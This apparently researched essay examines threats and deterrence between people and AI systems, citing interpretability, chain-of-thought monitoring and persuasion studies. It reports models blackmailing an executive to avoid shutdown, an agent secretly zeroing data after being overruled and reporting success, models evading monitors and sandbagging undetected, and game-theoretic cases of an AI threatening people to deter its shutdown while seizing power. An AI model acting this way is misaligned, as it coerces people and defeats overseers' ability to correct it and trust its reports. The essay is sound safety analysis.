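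But the AI can use this lower figure only if it knows it is one of the kinds that really occur. If it can't tell, it has to consider all the simulated AIs that are equally unsure, which still outnumber the real ones two to one. Soares accepts that an AI couldn't check by computing the history of the universe. But he thinks it would still favour the simplest explanation of what it sees, which is that it lives in an ordinary physical world rather than in one particular simulation within such a world. Matolcsi thinks the two explanations are equally simple, because specifying a computer on a distant planet takes no more information than specifying Earth.

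Soares thinks his step works but calls it an inelegant hack. He says there is still no good theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason about such questions. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the verdict of judges they both trusted, and Soares was willing to accept if they could agree on terms.

Matolcsi's counting seems right for an AI that can't tell whether it is real or simulated, since two-thirds of the AIs in his example would be wrong to assume they are real. An actual AI might still follow Soares's rule of assuming it is real, and the offer would then not protect the people in its world.

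Soares also questions how many civilisations succeed. Someone can give humanity a 20 per cent chance out of uncertainty, he says, without believing that a fifth of the possible histories from here end well. If success depended on 75 quantum coin tosses all going the right way, the survivors would struggle to buy even one star for the losers with everything they had. Matolcsi replies that the simulators could come from a history that separated from ours 200 years ago, provided that its people were similar enough to have the same idea.

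### Rival simulations and unpaid promises

A victorious AI could run simulations too. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq suggests it could do this to reassure its younger self that it can safely ignore the human offer. If AIs win 99 contests in 100, and each victorious AI runs only a tenth as many simulations as a victorious humanity would, the AI simulations outnumber the human ones by about ten to one.

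This could sway an AI that acts on the most likely explanation of its situation, but it shouldn't sway one that adds up the planets it stands to gain or lose. Its choice in the extra simulations has no effect on that total, so it still has to compare one planet in the real world with ten in a human simulation. Bushnaq himself doubts that the number of simulations should matter. He expects the AI to concede a share that depends on humanity's original chance of winning, and says this might be enough to keep people alive for a billion years or for only one year.

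The AI also has to believe that the simulators will hand over the planets they promised. They will owe them only once they are safe, when keeping the promise gains them nothing. Matolcsi foresees that his future self may no longer think the deal worthwhile, and wants to commit himself now. Wei Dai replies in the comments that nothing Matolcsi can do today will bind that future self, who may treat the promise like a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks an adult would probably honour such a vow if it involved only a hundred-millionth of his money. Wei Dai doubts this, because people who wanted to create as much value as possible would find even that fraction a real sacrifice.

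Another commenter points out that a young AI also won't know whether the simulators will reward it for sparing humanity. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, sparing humanity is worth 5*c* − (1 − *c*), so *c*, the probability that it is in a simulation, has to exceed 1/6 instead of 1/11 to make sparing humanity worthwhile.

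## How well can humans and AI systems read and influence each other today?

In the running example, commitment is worthwhile once the target reads threateners correctly more than 60 per cent of the time, and the threat stops working once the target has more than a 60 per cent chance of altering the threatener's mind. Researchers have mostly measured related skills, such as detecting lies or changing political opinions. Their results suggest that a developer's methods of reading and altering a model can all be misleading, and that AI systems predict individual people only moderately well but can be very persuasive.

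### Looking inside a model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of computation before it produces each word. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method for translating them into words, called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method estimates how strongly an activation would push the model towards producing that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, including many that it never produces.

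The researchers tried this on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario. The model, acting as an email assistant, read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens picked up "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" at the passage about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. These words showed what the model was considering, but not that it intended blackmail, which it never attempted in 180 unaltered runs of this kind.

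In another experiment, the researchers made the model begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases, so the internal objection was a poor guide to what it would do.

A target also wants to know how the threatener will act if the threat's condition is met. Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it received ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens at the start of its reply, while a comparison model showed almost none of these words. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed nothing unusual. The other model had learned to exploit biases in the automated judges that score answers during training,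 and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its activations even when the request had nothing to do with either.

The lens can therefore sometimes reveal a disposition before the model has occasion to act on it. But in both cases the researchers knew what the training had instilled, so they knew which words to look for. A developer searching for an unknown disposition to punish would have to guess the words, and might find nothing until someone had done something the model would punish. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the activations their lens can read.

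*Caught in the Act* (2025) trained classifiers on activations to recognise text in which a model is being deceptive. It found that they were competitive with outside judges who saw only the text, and that they were more accurate on larger models. Because the classifiers detect deception already under way, they might expose a bluff as the model makes it, but they are little help in predicting whether a model that makes a sincere threat will later carry it out.

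### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought. It is easier to interpret than activations, but the model has some control over it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

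These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Overall, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, OpenAI's technical documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

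Future models may be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about commitment races, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning readable.

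A model's written reasoning mostly reveals its present intentions. A model that would punish a transgression may have no reason to write about punishment until one happens. The more control models have over their written reasoning, the weaker it is as evidence. This also makes it harder for a model that means its threat to show that it does, because a bluffing model could write the same words.

### Running the model again

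A developer can estimate how often a model would punish a transgression by staging one many times and counting the punishments. Staging compliance as well lets the developer estimate both *p* and *q*. Developers already run large-scale tests. OpenAI, for example, compared Astra with Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its own programming work, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

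Repeated runs are the best of these methods for measuring a disposition, provided the model doesn't recognise the test. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in 71 per cent of runs that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the activations linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model said this in only 3 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

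If the runs were independent, finding no blackmail in 180 would normally let a tester conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 1.7 per cent. With the model's recognition of the test suppressed, the rate was 7 per cent. The model still refused in most of those runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. The edited model also differs slightly from the original, so 7 per cent may not be the rate at which the original would blackmail someone in a real case.

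### People who don't hold the model

These methods all require access to the model itself. Someone who can only talk to it is in a much weaker position. In *RogueAI* (2026), a public experiment in Italy, players questioned two AI agents and tried to work out which was deceiving them. They were right in 56.6 per cent of 415 sessions, below the 60 per cent threshold for commitment. The deceptive agent gave shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers, but the players didn't use these clues.

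A developer can also lose possession of a copy of its model. If a copy escaped, the developer could no longer inspect or retrain it, and it might change. Studying a copy the developer had kept would still show how the escaped one was disposed to act at first.

### How well can AI systems predict people?

An AI system can have a lot of information about a person and still predict them badly. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, surveyed them, and had them play five economic games for real money. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict participants' answers and choices it was not given.

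| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The group's most common answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey questions, the model's accuracy was fairly close to people's own consistency when they answered the same questions two weeks apart. The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. In the games, the interview didn't help, and the group average predicted people's choices just as well as the model did.

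A threat is more like the games than the survey, because the target has to predict what someone will do when acting would leave them worse off. Park and colleagues found that their simulated people behaved more like players who only want to maximise their earnings than the real people did. None of the games involved a threat. But an AI system with this tendency might think an angry person was bluffing when they were ready to punish it at a loss to themselves, and so do what the person had warned it not to do.

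Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested its simulations of those people on 164 new outcomes across 19 studies. Accuracy, measured by how close the predicted answer was to the real one, was 0.748, compared with 0.746 when the model was given only demographic details and 0.629 for random answers. Predictions correlated with people's real answers at only about 0.20. Similarly, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that when models inferred personality from someone's writing, their estimates often stayed close to the population average, which can keep the average error low without revealing much about the individual.

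A person's past choices may be more useful. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did, usually after seeing each person's earlier choices in the same task. In four economic games, it predicted human responses with 64 per cent accuracy. These are laboratory tasks, though, and an AI system may never have seen its developer decide whether to carry out a threat.

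### Can an AI system tell when a person is bluffing?

Lie detection is closer to the problem a target faces when a threat may be a bluff. Accuracy varies widely with the material. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had an older Google model judge whether people were lying in 12 studies. It did best on statements about feelings towards friends, with 57.7 per cent accuracy. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which detection was slightly better than chance on hotel reviews but nearly 80 per cent accurate on real trials.

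Researchers at UC San Diego studied *Golden Balls*, a British game show whose final two contestants discuss the prize and then each secretly choose to split it or steal it. Algorithms correctly predicted contestants' behaviour 74 per cent of the time, while more than 600 human judges managed 51 to 53 per cent. This is the most relevant result for threats because it concerns whether people do what they said they would. In the running example, a reader with 74 per cent accuracy would make commitment worthwhile for a human threatener. But the algorithms could use faces and voices, which a model reading typed messages cannot, and the contestants had no reason to try to fool an algorithm.

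People can mislead automated detectors of verbal deception. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that these detectors now reliably do better than human judges. But when people reworded statements to mislead one such detector, its performance fell further than when a language model reworded them.

Threats to shut down or retrain an AI system would also usually come from a company, while these studies are about predicting what individuals do. A company's decision may depend on its rules and on several people who disagree.

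### How reliably can developers change a model?

A developer with a model's files can easily copy the model or restore a saved version. The developer can also edit the model's activations while the model runs, or train it further. OpenAI encrypts the saved versions of Astra, which helps keep outsiders from gaining the same power.

Retraining is a less certain way to alter a model. After safety training, the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on such tasks independently, and the lens still showed some of the warning words. A developer who checked it only in conversation would have overestimated *m*, the chance that the alteration had worked.

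Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model indirectly, by teaching it to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and suppressing the activations that the training had introduced largely undid the improvement. Developers can therefore change what a model considers as well as what it says. But the experiment didn't involve a model committed to carrying out a threat, so it gives no estimate of *m* for that case.

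### How well can AI systems persuade people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

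Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results. Slowing the AI system down and limiting it to messages of human length reduced its persuasiveness to the level of the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them.

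In the fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

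These results do not measure how often an AI system could talk someone out of a threat. A 13-point shift in average opinion does not mean a 13 per cent chance of changing someone's decision. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey and had little at stake, whereas someone who threatens an AI system has a reason to resist persuasion and can refuse to talk to it. The fading of persuasion also matters more for some threats than others. If the target needs only an hour to do safely what the threat forbids, a brief change of mind may be enough, but a standing threat could regain its force within months.

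The study better supports another way of weakening a threat, which is changing what the threatener believes has happened. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. An AI system trying to hide a transgression might therefore find it easier to mislead people about the facts than to make them less willing to punish, though they could check its claims against other evidence.

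### Access in each direction

| Direction | Method | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans read AI | Inspecting activations | Gurnee and colleagues found signs of deliberation and of some trained-in dispositions | Needs the model, and some reasoning may bypass the lens |
| Humans read AI | Written reasoning | OpenAI monitors it, but found Astra harder to monitor than Sol | The model can leave out what matters |
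| Humans read AI | Repeated runs | Counts of behaviour, such as no blackmail in 180 runs | The model may recognise the test |
| Humans read AI | Conversation alone | 56.6 per cent accuracy in *RogueAI* | Little better than guessing |
| AI reads humans | Predicting answers and choices | Park and colleagues predicted 72.8 per cent of survey answers | No better than the group average in games for money |
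| AI reads humans | Detecting lies | 57.7 per cent at best for Markowitz and Levine, 74 per cent at UC San Diego | Varies with the material, and people can disguise lies |
| Humans alter AI | Retraining and editing | Both changed behaviour in tests by Gurnee and colleagues | Old behaviour can persist in situations nobody checks |
| Humans alter AI | Copying and resetting | Possible for anyone who holds the files | No effect on copies held elsewhere |
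| AI alters humans | Persuasion | Hackenburg and colleagues measured a shift of about 13 points | Mostly fades within months, and untested on threats |

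## How do language models make threats and respond to them?

Researchers can compare what a language model writes to itself, what it announces to the other side and what it then does. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made this comparison in simulated nuclear crises, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns.

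### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

Each turn, a model wrote a private assessment of the crisis and its opponent, and predicted the opponent's next move. It then wrote a public signal, saying what it intended to do that turn and how it would respond to the opponent's later actions. Last, it chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender through sanctions and conventional war to nuclear attacks on cities. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but each had a hidden score, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Payne used these scores to measure how far a model's action departed from its signal.

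Neither side could read the other's private assessment. Both chose at the same time, and each saw the other's signal and action only on the next turn. A signal about the current turn therefore came too late to deter the opponent. Only a warning about later turns could deter, and the opponent had to judge it by how well earlier signals had matched actions.

| Model | Action matched signal | Went further | Fell short | Opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" |
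|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 26% |

Payne counted a signal and an action as matching if their scores were within 50 points of each other. This standard is loose for conventional conflict. Large-scale exercises score 40 and a full-scale assault scores 80, so announcing exercises and then launching an assault would count as a match. The standard is stricter for nuclear options, because most steps between them are larger than 50 points. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. Payne attributes this contrast to cunning, but the scale may explain part of it.

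Opponents seldom backed down. They de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and deployments as well as strikes. When a model had used nuclear weapons or gone further up the scale, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time, although an appendix gives only 4 cases in 28, or 14 per cent. Payne also identified 285 explicit conditional threats. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent.

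These percentages are not enough to conclude that the threats failed. A deterrent threat succeeds if the opponent stays where it is, but Payne groups opponents that held their position with those that escalated. Judging the threats also requires knowing how often opponents de-escalated on turns when nobody had made one. A rate of 10 per cent would mean that threats were helping, and a rate of 40 per cent would mean that they were making matters worse.

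The rules favoured escalation too. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. In several scenarios, the players were told that backing down would ruin their alliances or their country's standing. Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the mildest action any took was to return forces to their starting positions. Unlike these players, a real government has a population to lose and might give up some territory to avoid a nuclear war.

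### A reputation for restraint

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats, and Payne found that it consistently failed to back them with comparable action. Its opponents still rated its resolve as highly credible more often than that of the other models, because they found its restraint credible. In the games without a fixed deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models, which escalated because they expected it to hold back.

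Twelve games had a deadline, after which the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 won six of the eight it played, and the average score of its actions rose from 78 to 200. In one game against Gemini, it spent 18 turns establishing a pattern of restraint. On the eighteenth, it signalled a nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional assault. On the next turn, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it said.

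Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, but he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. On the final turn, GPT-5.2 accurately signaled the nuclear campaign it chose, but Gemini couldn't see that signal before making its own choice. GPT-5.2's private explanation was that it was losing and had almost no time left to recover. This looks more like a tendency that depended on the deadline than a deception planned long in advance.

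Reading GPT-5.2's private text might have helped its opponents. In another deadline game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. An opponent who saw this in time would have known that GPT-5.2's earlier restraint no longer reliably predicted what it would do. Rerunning the games with one side's private assessment visible to the other would test this directly.

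Payne also reports that the few successful cases of deterrence involved models that had already shown they would follow through on threats, but his counts give this little support. Claude's conditional threats led to de-escalation 29 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2's 27 per cent, although Claude acted on its warnings more consistently. When models used nuclear weapons, the opponent backed down after 2 of GPT-5.2's 7 uses, 1 of Claude's 12 and 1 of Gemini's 9. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 may have done better because nobody expected it to strike, but four successes in total are too few to choose between the two explanations.

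Credible threats on both sides didn't reliably prevent escalation either. When Claude played itself, each side found the other credible, yet they reached the nuclear level on the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The deterrence condition helps explain the difference. If a player expects its opponent to escalate whatever the player does, *q* is high as well as *p*, and the player gains little by holding back.

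Accidents could raise *q* further. On 46 turns, the simulation made an action more severe than the model had chosen. Models were prompted to consider revealing this, but none told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, and opponents treated it as deliberate.

Twenty-one games are too few to measure any of these patterns precisely. The deadlines also came with their own stories, such as a plot to overthrow the player's government, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently.

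### Blackmail by models facing replacement

The players in Payne's crises had instructions to compete, but Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) looked for threats that models made without being asked. The researchers gave 16 models the role of an email assistant like the one in the previous section. The assistant discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Claude Opus 4 wrote to the executive, Kyle Johnson, that it would tell his colleagues and others about the affair if he went ahead, and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

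The researchers ran each version of the scenario 100 times per model. In one version, the model had an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction, and was due to be replaced by a model that shared the company's view. In another, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement shared its priorities.

| Model | Blackmail with replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail with replacement alone |
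|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so finding a secret was not enough by itself to make the models threaten people. GPT-4.1 seems to have threatened Kyle to serve its assigned goal, since it stopped almost entirely when it had none. Claude Opus 4 needed little more than the prospect of being replaced. These rates describe older models that newer ones have since superseded.

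Opus 4's message contains both parts of a deterrent threat, a harm if Kyle proceeds and a promise of silence if he doesn't. Kyle would have had reason to doubt both, because if he refused, the model had only until five o'clock to send or schedule the messages, and if he conceded, it would still have the information about the affair. Anthropic measured how often models made the threat, not how often they would have carried it out if Kyle had refused.

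In a few runs, models revealed the affair instead of threatening Kyle. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once emailed his wife, pretending to be an automated security system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told every employee. These runs suggest that some models were willing to inflict this kind of harm. But they did it to disrupt the shutdown while they still could, which is a different motive from punishing someone who has already ignored a warning.

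### Was the scenario too contrived?

An obvious criticism is that the researchers designed the experiment to produce blackmail. They repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often. They also ruled out other options by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached. Anthropic acknowledges that placing the affair and the shutdown so close together may have suggested to the model that it should use the affair to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

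Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it classified its situation as real, the opposite of what we would expect if the models were only playing along with an obvious story. The researchers asked it to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it classified the situation as real 21.4 per cent of the time and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of those cases. It classified the situation as an evaluation 64.8 per cent of the time and blackmailed him in 6.5 per cent of those cases.

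This is a good reply to the idea that the models were just acting out a drama, though a model's statement about what it believes may not reflect what determines its behaviour. It doesn't address the complaint that the models lacked alternatives. A model with an honest way to object might have used it, so the 96 per cent figure shows what Opus 4 did without that option and is little evidence of how often real deployments would put it in that position.

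Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage only partly helped, reducing how often it did so from 96 to 37 per cent.

### What newer models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never used blackmail in this evaluation. Anthropic now thinks the blackmail by earlier models came mainly from their initial training on large amounts of text. Their later safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, which did too little to discourage blackmail in models acting on their own.

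How Anthropic removed the behaviour affects what can be inferred from it about a model's disposition. Training a model on examples in which an AI system resisted similar temptations lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. The researchers got the same improvement, with far less data, from examples in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These examples differed greatly from the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

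Training on artificial temptations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. It also occasionally resorted to blackmail when researchers suppressed its recognition of the test. A perfect score on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence that a model would never make a threat.

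Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new kinds of misconduct in newer models from six developers. In one scenario, the model was a research agent that had objected to an experiment on another AI system, and the project leader had overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and recorded whether the model complied, refused, interfered openly or interfered secretly.

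Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run, it reasoned that the team would restart the job if it cancelled it, so it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, though many of them blocked or changed the experiment and told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they had searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct and had adjusted this one using only some of the models.

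The scenario suggests one reason a capable agent might not bother with threats, although it doesn't measure them. A threat is useful when the other side controls the outcome. Gemini could change the outcome directly, and a warning would have given the team a chance to stop it. Developers who watch only for threats would miss an agent that acts without making one.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code submitted by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his decision, without first threatening to do so. One incident can't establish how often agents would do this, but it shows that an agent can go beyond threats and harm someone to coerce him.

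### Does threatening a model change what it does?

Anthropic describes the planned shutdown in its blackmail experiments as a threat to the model, but nobody in the scenario offered to cancel it in return for good behaviour. It was an announcement, like the torturer's in Schiller's example, so the experiments don't show how models respond to conditional threats.

Some users threaten to punish a model if it answers wrongly. Meincke and co-authors at the Wharton School tested such threats in 2025 on two sets of difficult questions. They found that threats, like offers of a tip, generally made no significant difference to a model's overall score, although changing the prompt could make the model more or less accurate on particular questions.

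*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that threatening prompts exposed weaknesses in some cases and improved performance in others. It calls these links correlational. Threatening prompts are also more complex, draw attention to the task and may raise expectations about the answer. Any of these could change performance without the model responding to the threat itself. Comparing threatening prompts with equally long and urgent prompts that contain no threat would help separate these explanations.

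Even a clean result would reveal little about deterrence. A threat works by changing a choice, and a model that is already trying to answer correctly has no better choice to switch to. It also has little reason to believe a stranger's threat to destroy it. A more informative test would offer the model something it tends to pursue, forbid the model from taking it, and vary both the punishment and the evidence that it would be carried out. The surrogate-goal experiments came closer to this, since the model could give in or refuse.

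### Do models mean their threats?

Payne's match rates compare a model's signal for each turn with its action on that turn. They don't measure how often a model carried out a conditional threat after the opponent met the condition. Grouping turns by the action taken also hides bluffs. If Claude signalled a nuclear strike and then sent only conventional forces, the turn would count among its low-level actions, so a low rate of bluffing among its high-level actions doesn't show that it carried out its most serious threats.

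In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, human players who had threatened to punish did so more often than those who had made no threat. Testing language models the same way would require many runs in which the target defies the model's threat, along with runs in which the model makes no threat. Without that comparison, a target could not tell whether the threat was evidence of what the model would do.

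The contrast between Payne's open-ended and deadline games suggests that how often a model punishes transgressions depends heavily on the circumstances. A developer who staged a transgression with plenty of time remaining might find that GPT-5.2 seldom punished it, and then wrongly expect the same restraint when the model was about to lose.

### When models can read each other's code

A model can make its intentions easier to check by letting a program decide for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that read each other's source code before play begins, as CliqueBot and FairBot do.

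The best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about such code. When two models played each other, they wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. The researchers also simulated an evolving population of models, some told to cooperate, some to deceive and some to maximise their own payoffs. The population settled on approximate program equilibria, in which no player could gain much by submitting a different program.

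A program that punishes any transgression would also remove the problem of following through, as an automatic device does, because it runs as written.

Reading the code tells the target what this program will do in this game, but not whether the model that wrote it would punish anyone if the model could decide for itself, or what the model would submit next time. Each side in these games can also read the other's code, so the games don't test what happens when only the target can read the threatener.

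## Do threats between humans and an AI deter both sides or cancel out?

In most of the cases so far, one side has threatened and the other has decided whether to heed the threat, but humans and a capable AI could each do both at once. Humans might threaten to shut down or retrain an AI that tries to seize power, while the AI threatens to harm people if they try to shut it down or retrain it. States that threaten each other's AI projects, by contrast, can't retrain or reset each other. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the prospect of a shared catastrophe doesn't restrain a race between such states, because it lowers every player's payoff equally.

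If both threats work, the two sides deter each other. If only one works, the side that made it can do as it likes while the other is deterred. If each side has neutralised the other's threat, only their own wishes keep them from open conflict, in which humans try to disable the AI and the AI tries to take power.

### Applying the deterrence condition in both directions

Suppose either side can transgress, and the payoffs for transgressing and punishing are the same as in the running example. Each side then refrains if transgressing raises its chance of being punished by more than 0.4. For now, assume that neither side harms the other when the other refrains.

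Humans would punish a power grab with probability 0.9, but the AI can disable their threat 60 per cent of the time, perhaps by talking the people in charge out of it or by blocking their commands. That leaves a 0.36 chance of punishment, which is too low to deter the AI. The AI would certainly punish an attempt to shut it down, and humans can disable that threat only 20 per cent of the time. The remaining 0.8 chance of punishment deters humans from shutting the AI down, while the AI is free to seize power.

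| Who can disable the other's threat | Chance that humans punish the AI | Chance that the AI punishes humans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 1.00 | Both refrain |
| Humans, 70% of the time | 0.90 | 0.30 | Only the AI refrains |
| The AI, 70% of the time | 0.27 | 1.00 | Only humans refrain |
| The AI 60%, humans 20% | 0.36 | 0.80 | Only humans refrain |
| Both, 20% of the time | 0.72 | 0.80 | Both refrain |
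| Both, 70% of the time | 0.27 | 0.30 | Neither refrains |

The humans' threat no longer deters the AI once the AI can disable it more than 5/9 of the time (about 56 per cent), while the limit for humans disabling the AI's threat is 60 per cent. Just below these limits both threats still deter, so a slight improvement in one side's access can end a stable peace.

The table assumes both sides know these figures. If one side secretly disables the other's threat, the other side may keep relying on it, as in the nuclear case.

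In the last row, each side does better by transgressing, whatever it expects the other to do. When both transgress, the AI ends at −5.6 on average and humans at −5.81. Both would have ended at 0 if both had refrained, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the threats had vanished entirely, each side would have gained 4 and lost 6, ending at −2. The averages are lower because each weakened threat sometimes survives, and the side that made it then carries out a punishment that deterred nobody.

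The two threats also interfere with each other, because the AI threatens to retaliate against the same shutdown that the humans threaten as punishment. Shutting the AI down after a power grab would lower the humans' payoff by 3, and a 0.8 chance of losing another 10 to retaliation would raise their expected loss to 11. A bond or reputation that would make them punish at a loss of 3 may not be enough at a loss of 11. If the AI can disable the humans' threat 20 per cent of the time, that threat stops deterring the AI once the humans' willingness to punish falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

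The AI has a similar problem, because a quick shutdown might remove its ability to retaliate. Its threat deters only if a copy elsewhere, or something it has arranged beforehand, can carry out the punishment without it. Humans who doubted that it had made such arrangements might shut it down quickly, hoping to escape punishment.

### Why conflict might be the default

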